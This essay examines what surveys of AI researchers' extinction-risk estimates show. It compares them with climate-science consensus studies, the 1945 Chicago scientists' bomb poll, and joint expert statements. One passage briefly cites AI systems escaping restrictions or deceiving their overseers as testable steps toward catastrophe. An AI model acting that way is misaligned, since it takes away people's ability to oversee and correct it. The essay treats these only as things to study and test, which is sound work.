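Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that powerful AI arrives this century, and a 6% chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. Her overall estimate is 3%. If she raises the 50% to 90% because of recent progress, her overall estimate rises to 5.4%. But that progress is not direct evidence about the 6%, which could be far too high or far too low.

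Errors about speed matter even less for most of the ESPAI figures, because the questions behind them either assume HLMI or set no deadline. A respondent who learns that HLMI will arrive in 2035 instead of 2060 need not change her answer, unless she thinks an earlier arrival is more dangerous.

Between May and June 2026, the experts on the LEAP panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

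| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If these were the only two possibilities, an expert who held the median views and gave rapid progress a 10% chance would put the risk by 2100 at 2.8%. One who gave it a 50% chance would put it at 6%. So if experts have been underestimating progress, their own forecasts imply that they should be more worried. This follows from their beliefs, but the risk estimates used here, 10% with rapid progress and 2% otherwise, are guesses that aren't based on any past cases.

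The ESPAI's 5% median for the next hundred years falls between the two LEAP figures for 2100, but the surveys covered different events. The LEAP question was about the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, or over 800 million people. Such a disaster could leave most people alive, so it should be more likely than extinction. However, the ESPAI also covered a future in which machines permanently take power without killing many people, which the LEAP question excluded.

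According to Forecasting Research Institute figures, the median superforecaster saw a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, higher than the median expert's 62%. If superforecasters still think extinction much less likely than experts do, the disagreement must be mostly about how such an event could escalate to human extinction. Some LEAP forecasters expected early disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of the population. Whether they are right depends on how governments respond, and a career in machine learning gives no special knowledge of that.

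## Whether a survey can stand in for scientific consensus

Poor individual guesses would matter less if the whole field agreed for good reasons. People who quote "half of AI researchers" are often appealing to what science has found, like people who say that 97% of climate scientists accept human-caused warming. The 2024 survey might support such an appeal by showing that researchers agree on how large the risk is, agree that it is too large to ignore, or agree on what to do about it.

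### Size, seriousness and policy

Researchers don't agree on the size of the extinction risk. In a September 2026 newsletter post, the political commentator Richard Hanania gives the quartiles of the December 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%. Even within the middle half of the answers, the highest estimate is about 25 times the lowest.

The case that researchers consider the risk too large to ignore is much stronger. If the lower quartile is 1%, at least three quarters of respondents gave 1% or more, which would be an alarming figure for an aircraft or a reactor. Non-response bias could mean that the true share is only half, but people who give at least 1% would have to be three times as likely to answer as everyone else, the ratio Christiano considered implausibly large. However, only 51% gave 10% or more, and a slight difference in response rates could remove that majority.

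Whether the surveys show consensus on policy depends on the policy. Portfolio reports that 72% of respondents in 2024 wanted more or much more AI safety research. After the previous round, TIME wrote that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise such research, although about 30% of respondents had not asked for more of it. Still, the majority is large and has lasted. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives the share as 47% in 2016 and 68% in its own 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, so most of the rise came years before ChatGPT. Respondents are asked about priority relative to the current level, so if the field has grown since the earlier surveys, people who still want more are asking for more than earlier respondents did.

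However, "safety research" is a broad term. The 2019 survey described it as work on making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend. AI Impacts defines it as research aimed at reducing the risks of AI, with examples ranging from long-term existential threats to biased models. A researcher who dismisses the risk of extinction could easily want more of this work. Respondents can also agree without weighing it against other uses of the money, because the question doesn't include any.

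No such majority exists on the pace of development. In 2024, 34% of respondents favored a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* reported a similar split in 2023, with 27% for the current pace and about 35% for slower, which leaves about 38% for faster. The share favoring a slower pace therefore barely changed between the rounds, although more of those respondents chose "much slower" in 2024.

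A campaigner could truthfully say that 63% of researchers in 2024 did not favour speeding up, and a company could say the same about slowing down. Both totals include the 29% who chose the current pace.

### When agreement is evidence

Even a field that agreed on all three points could be wrong. *When is consensus knowledge based?*, by the philosopher Boaz Miller (2013), points out that researchers can agree because they share a bias or are fighting a common enemy. Miller treats knowledge as one possible explanation of an agreement and names three conditions under which it is the best one: social calibration, apparent consilience of evidence, and social diversity.

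Social calibration means the researchers use terms in the same sense and accept the same standards of evidence. Without it, they may be giving the same answer to different questions. The ESPAI does badly here, since respondents had to decide for themselves what "disempowerment" covers and whether to account for future regulation.

Specialists in AI risk don't agree on which danger matters most. Saeri and colleagues found "dispersion rather than consensus" in the three main concerns each of their experts picked from 24 risks. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by 26.8% of the experts, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5%. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have been picked by 12.5%, so the most common choice was picked only about twice as often as expected by chance.

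Consilience means that different kinds of evidence point to the same conclusion. Such agreement is unlikely to be luck, because unrelated methods are unlikely to go wrong in the same direction. Miller calls it "apparent" consilience because people judging a consensus can't be certain that the evidence really converges. A poll that asks for a number but no reasons can't show consilience, because the results would be the same whether a thousand researchers had each worked through a separate argument or had all repeated a figure from the same podcast.

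A poll can help show whether people with opposed interests and different backgrounds accept the same conclusion. If they do, their interests don't explain why. The ESPAI's respondents come from many countries and from both universities and companies, and in 2023 academics and industry staff gave the same median. That counts against the idea that only a single clique is concerned. But they were all AI researchers, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that the whole profession overrates the power of its technology. Testing that would require surveying people outside the profession.

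The philosopher Steve Fuller calls a consensus accidental if each person reached the same belief separately, for private reasons, and essential if the group reached it together. The ESPAI measures beliefs of the accidental kind. Researchers answer alone, usually in a quarter of an hour, and never have to defend their figure to a colleague who gave a different one. Fuller accepts only essential consensus as genuine. Miller is less demanding and thinks shared concepts and standards of evidence are enough, even if people disagree about deeper matters.

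Vridar (2025), a blog on history and religion, draws a rule of thumb for outsiders from the philosopher Aviezer Tucker. An outsider has good reason to trust a consensus if nobody coerced it, a large and varied group holds it, and the dissenters are so alike that their common bias is easy to see. The ESPAI respondents answered freely and are a large group. But the people who think AI extinction unlikely don't share an obvious bias. They include academics with no stake in an AI company and many of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. The people who think it likely are also varied, so Tucker's rule gives an outsider no reason to dismiss either side.

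Close agreement isn't enough either. The language models that Kauk questioned agreed more closely than the researchers did, but probably not independently.

### The comparison with climate science

The studies behind the climate figure measured something different from the ESPAI. In 2004 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes published an analysis of 928 journal abstracts on climate change. Three quarters accepted, openly or by implication, that human activity was causing most of the recent warming. The rest dealt with methods or the ancient climate and took no position, and none of the 928 rejected the claim.

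Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published a poll of earth scientists in 2009. They invited 10,257 to take part, and 3,146 replied. One question was whether human activity is "a significant contributing factor" in changing global temperatures. Of all respondents, 82% said yes. Among the specialists who published mainly on climate change, 75 of the 77 who answered said yes (97%).

That is a smaller group than the 162 people behind "half of AI researchers". Anyone who rejects the AI figure only because the sample was small would have to reject this one too. The pattern in the answers is more informative than the sample size, because agreement increased with expertise. In AI, specialists in the danger give higher figures than other researchers but don't agree with one another.

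In 2013 John Cook and colleagues published the largest of the three studies, a review of 11,944 abstracts. About two thirds expressed no view on the cause of global warming, 33% endorsed human causes and fewer than 1% rejected them. Among the abstracts that took a position, 97% endorsed human causes. Critics objected to leaving out the abstracts that expressed no view, though authors in a settled field have little reason to restate its basic findings. Cook's team also asked authors to classify their own papers. Only 14% replied, about the same as the ESPAI's response rate in 2023, and the result was again 97%. Non-response mattered less here because the papers were public and other people could classify them independently.

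In all three studies, the percentage is the share of scientists or papers that support a statement about cause, so 97% agreement doesn't mean a 97% chance that people are warming the planet. The ESPAI's median of 10% is a probability, but it doesn't measure how many people agree with it. The closest equivalent to Doran and Zimmerman's result would be the share of AI researchers who accept a specific claim, such as "present methods cannot reliably control a system more capable than people". AI Impacts' extinction questions don't measure that.

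Scientists had also tested the climate claim before anyone counted how many scientists accepted it. If greenhouse gases are causing the warming, the lower atmosphere should warm while the stratosphere cools. A brighter sun would warm both. Balloon and satellite measurements showed the stratosphere cooling, and a different result would have damaged the theory. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, applies the same standard to predictions about extinction in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*: "You need to be able to prove or disprove them."

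Nobody can test in advance whether AI will cause human extinction, because only the catastrophe itself would settle the question. But researchers can test parts of the argument, such as whether AI systems escape restrictions or deceive the people overseeing them. A survey about those parts would be closer to the studies of scientific consensus on climate change. Agreement on them still wouldn't establish how likely extinction is, because many steps lie between an AI system escaping a test environment and the end of humanity.

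The comparison is unfair to AI researchers in one respect, because climate scientists also disagree when the answer depends on what people will do. In 2024 the Guardian asked hundreds of senior authors of reports by the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change how far temperatures would rise this century. Almost half expected at least 3°C, while 6% thought the world would limit warming to 1.5°C. This spread does not discredit climate science, because the scientists agree on what causes warming and how much a given amount of carbon dioxide adds. AI researchers have no comparable agreement on how AI might cause extinction.

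When the IPCC states its confidence in a finding, it rates the evidence (limited, medium or robust) separately from the agreement among experts (low, medium or high). The ESPAI measures only agreement. If every AI researcher had answered 10%, agreement would be high but the evidence would still be limited.

### Whether expert agreement changes people's minds

People cite a consensus because they expect it to persuade. In 2015 Sander van der Linden and colleagues reported an experiment with about 1,100 Americans, some of whom read that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change was happening. The message raised readers' estimates of scientific agreement by about 13 percentage points. Their belief in climate change, worry and support for action also rose, but by much less.

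Later studies found similar results. In 2022 Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Learning about a consensus raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and their belief in the scientific claim by 0.12, a small one. A trial with more than 10,000 participants in 27 countries, published in 2024, found that the 97% message slightly increased belief in climate change and worry about it but did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis had no further effect.

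Messages about the scientific consensus on climate change work by correcting many people's belief that climate scientists are more divided than they are. Surveys of AI researchers show no agreement comparable to the 97% figure for climate scientists. One could accurately report that half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance, or that a quarter gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. These two summaries might well have opposite effects, because the first emphasizes the risk and the second emphasizes the disagreement.

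The Harvard study *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured the effect of an hour of argument, but did not separately test how people respond to learning what researchers think. A trial could show randomly assigned groups the median estimate, the share of researchers who put the risk at 10% or more, or the quartiles, and then ask each group how worried they are and whether they believe experts agree. That would also show how many readers mistake the "half of AI researchers" claim for a consensus.

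### The Chicago poll of July 1945

Scientists building a dangerous technology answered a poll about it long before the ESPAI. In July 1945 the physicist Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, asked its director, Farrington Daniels, to poll the staff on how the United States should use the atomic bomb against Japan. John Ptak (2008), a dealer in rare science books, says Daniels was to poll about 250 scientists. According to Gizmodo, 150 replied. If both figures are right, the response rate was about 60%, four times the ESPAI's in 2023.

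The sample was less systematic than that rate implies. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) told Compton that he took the questions to eight section chiefs, who were to show them to "some of the members" of their groups, so the chiefs could influence who took part. Each participant read the options and put the number of the chosen one in an envelope.

Online copies of the memo date the vote Thursday 18 July, but that day was a Wednesday. Thursday 12 July is more likely, and it fits Ptak's statement that the poll came before the Trinity test of 16 July, the first explosion of an atomic bomb.

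The question, reprinted in Foreign Policy In Focus, asked which of five procedures came "closest to your choice". The options, slightly shortened, and the votes were as follows.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weapons in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a "military demonstration" in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
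| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the weapons publicly but withhold them from military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapons as secret as possible and don't use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

The question did not explain what a "military demonstration" was. It could mean a harmless explosion that Japan's leaders would see. Scientists at the same laboratory had proposed something like this a month earlier in the Franck Report, which the Nuclear Secrecy Blog quotes as recommending a demonstration before representatives of the United Nations "on the desert or a barren" island. But the word "military" and the location in Japan could also mean dropping one bomb on a real target and then demanding surrender, in which case Hiroshima itself could count as the demonstration.

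Compton seems to have understood "military demonstration" in the more violent sense. On 24 July he forwarded the poll result to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, a senior officer of the project, and said that a military demonstration was strongly favoured and was also his own preference. Yet in June he had served on the four-man scientific panel that advised the government on the bomb, and Ptak quotes the panel as concluding that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." Unless Compton changed his mind in those five weeks, he must have counted a military demonstration as a kind of direct use.

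Boing Boing's *The Manhattan Project Poll on the Use of Atomic Weapons, July 1945* (2008) notes that Compton and Daniels published the poll in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in February 1948. Compton included it again in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*. Readers have drawn opposite lessons from it. Gizmodo, quoting Ptak, says that 87% of the scientists favoured some sort of military use. That total combines the first three options, so it includes the 39 people who wanted to start with a demonstration in the United States and might have hoped never to go further. Foreign Policy In Focus printed the poll under a headline suggesting that there might be no Hiroshima Day if the government had listened to the scientists. The same counts also support that reading, because 83% chose an option that began with some kind of demonstration.

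Even if all 250 scientists had voted, the argument would not have been settled, because nobody would know how many of those who chose the most popular option accepted the bombing of a city. The government would have learned far more from one additional question about whether the first bomb should fall on an inhabited place. The ESPAI's question about pace is ambiguous in the same way. "Slower" could mean a few months of extra testing or an international ban lasting decades, and a politician who promised either could claim the support of the same 34%.

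### What the spread means for a non-expert

Hanania thinks the survey gives outsiders almost no guidance. He argues that non-experts can usually trust an expert consensus, but that these answers show "the field can't agree on anything". He compares the 2024 figures with a chart from 2022 in which experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.1% to 100%, spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

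He is right that researchers disagree about the size of the risk, and averaging estimates of 1% and 25% does not change that. But "anything" goes too far, because a majority supported more safety research and three quarters put the risk at 1% or more.

A commenter on Hanania's article argues that the spread hardly matters, because 2% and 17% call for "very similar policy responses". In either case, the commenter says, governments should try to reduce the risk by a few orders of magnitude, and reaching 0.01% takes much the same kind of effort from 17% as from 2%. This argument works for precautions with few drawbacks, but less well for measures that carry their own dangers. For example, a long pause might halve the risk from AI but add three percentage points of risk from elsewhere, perhaps because a rival state ignored the pause. If the risk from AI were 17%, the pause would cut it by 8.5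 points and lower the total risk by 5.5, but if it were 2%, the pause would cut it by one point and raise the total by two.

People whose estimates vary this much should therefore agree on precautions that require little sacrifice and disagree on drastic ones. The survey found roughly this pattern, with 72% in favor of more safety research and an even split over the pace of AI development. AI Impacts could check whether the varying extinction estimates explain that split by comparing the figures given by people who chose "slower" and "faster". If the two groups gave similar figures, the disagreement would have more to do with the benefits people expect, or with what they think a slowdown would achieve.

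According to the same reply, much of the probability of avoiding extinction comes from futures in which AI never becomes superhuman, and in those futures it doesn't cure every disease either. An AI that could cure every disease would be much more likely to be able to kill everyone. So a person who sees a 90% chance of survival shouldn't treat it as a 90% chance of enormous benefits.

People also differ in how much risk they will accept, which the ESPAI doesn't measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) announced a survey of American national security professionals that compared the risk they saw of an AI-caused catastrophe with the risk they would tolerate in pursuing global AI leadership. A majority put the risk at or above the level they would tolerate. This comparison avoids some of the disagreement over numbers, since someone who sees a 2% risk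 and would accept 1% gives the same answer as someone who sees 17% and would accept 10%. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on AI, supported the survey, and the respondents were not AI researchers. But AI Impacts could easily add a similar question to the ESPAI, and the answers would bear more directly on policy than a more precise mean would.

### Statements and assessments

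Experts can also express a shared view by signing a statement. In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety and reprinted by International Business Times. They agreed that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger that AI causes human extinction, as it should with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability and proposes no policy, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% can both sign it. The signatories do agree that the risk is too large to ignore.

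A list of signatures shows who agrees but not how many people declined to sign, so it can't show what share of a field holds a view. Many researchers don't respond to the ESPAI, but it does record the views of sceptics who do. On the other hand, signatories publicly endorse the same statement and can be asked to defend it, while survey respondents are anonymous and aren't asked to defend their estimates.

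More specific texts attract narrower groups. Hsiao (2026) reported in *AI researchers urge international safeguards as industry pushes for mechanisms* that more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for an international framework that could deliberately slow the most advanced development if the risks outpaced human oversight. Because the slowdown is conditional, people who think the risks have already outpaced oversight can support the same framework as people who think they may never do so.

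The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably. A divided field is therefore enough to keep the ban in place, whereas Hanania concludes from the same division that outsiders have little to go on. The two positions differ on who bears the burden of proof, which a survey cannot settle.

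If governments adopted the condition, they would need a way to tell when scientists had met it. A survey could show much more easily that the condition was unmet than that it was met. The 2024 results show that it was unmet, since a quarter of respondents put the risk at 25% or more. If a later survey produced a median of 0.1%, with hardly any answers above 1%, researchers might have proved that their methods work, but they might also have grown used to the danger, or the worried ones might have left the field. Under Miller's conditions, governments would also need to see the separate lines of evidence behind the new confidence.

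Scientists can set out such evidence in a joint paper. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It examines whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months. The answer depends partly on *r*, a measure of how strongly extra research effort speeds up progress once AI does all the research. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The paper cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, with substantial uncertainty, and reports mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would prevent the acceleration.

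A critic can dispute the estimate of *r* or collect better data, which nobody can do with a median of 10%. The paper has the usual weakness of a joint statement, since its 22 authors chose to write together and don't represent the field. It gives no probability of extinction but argues that the possibility of losing control is serious enough to need urgent attention, so it too shows agreement that the danger isn't negligible.

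The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of existing research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is the nearest equivalent to an IPCC report. It states that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair, writers or advisers, or of the governments that supported it. A reader therefore can't assume that every contributor believes every sentence in it. In an earlier edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the writers said that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", about capabilities, risks and ways of reducing them.

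The same writers did agree on several claims that other researchers can check, including two about the limits of current methods. Researchers could not explain in understandable terms how general-purpose AI models reach their outputs, and no existing technique gave a quantitative guarantee that an advanced model was safe. A single technique that gave such a guarantee would refute the second claim. Neither claim is an estimate of extinction risk, but both help explain why people who know the technology well can give such different estimates.
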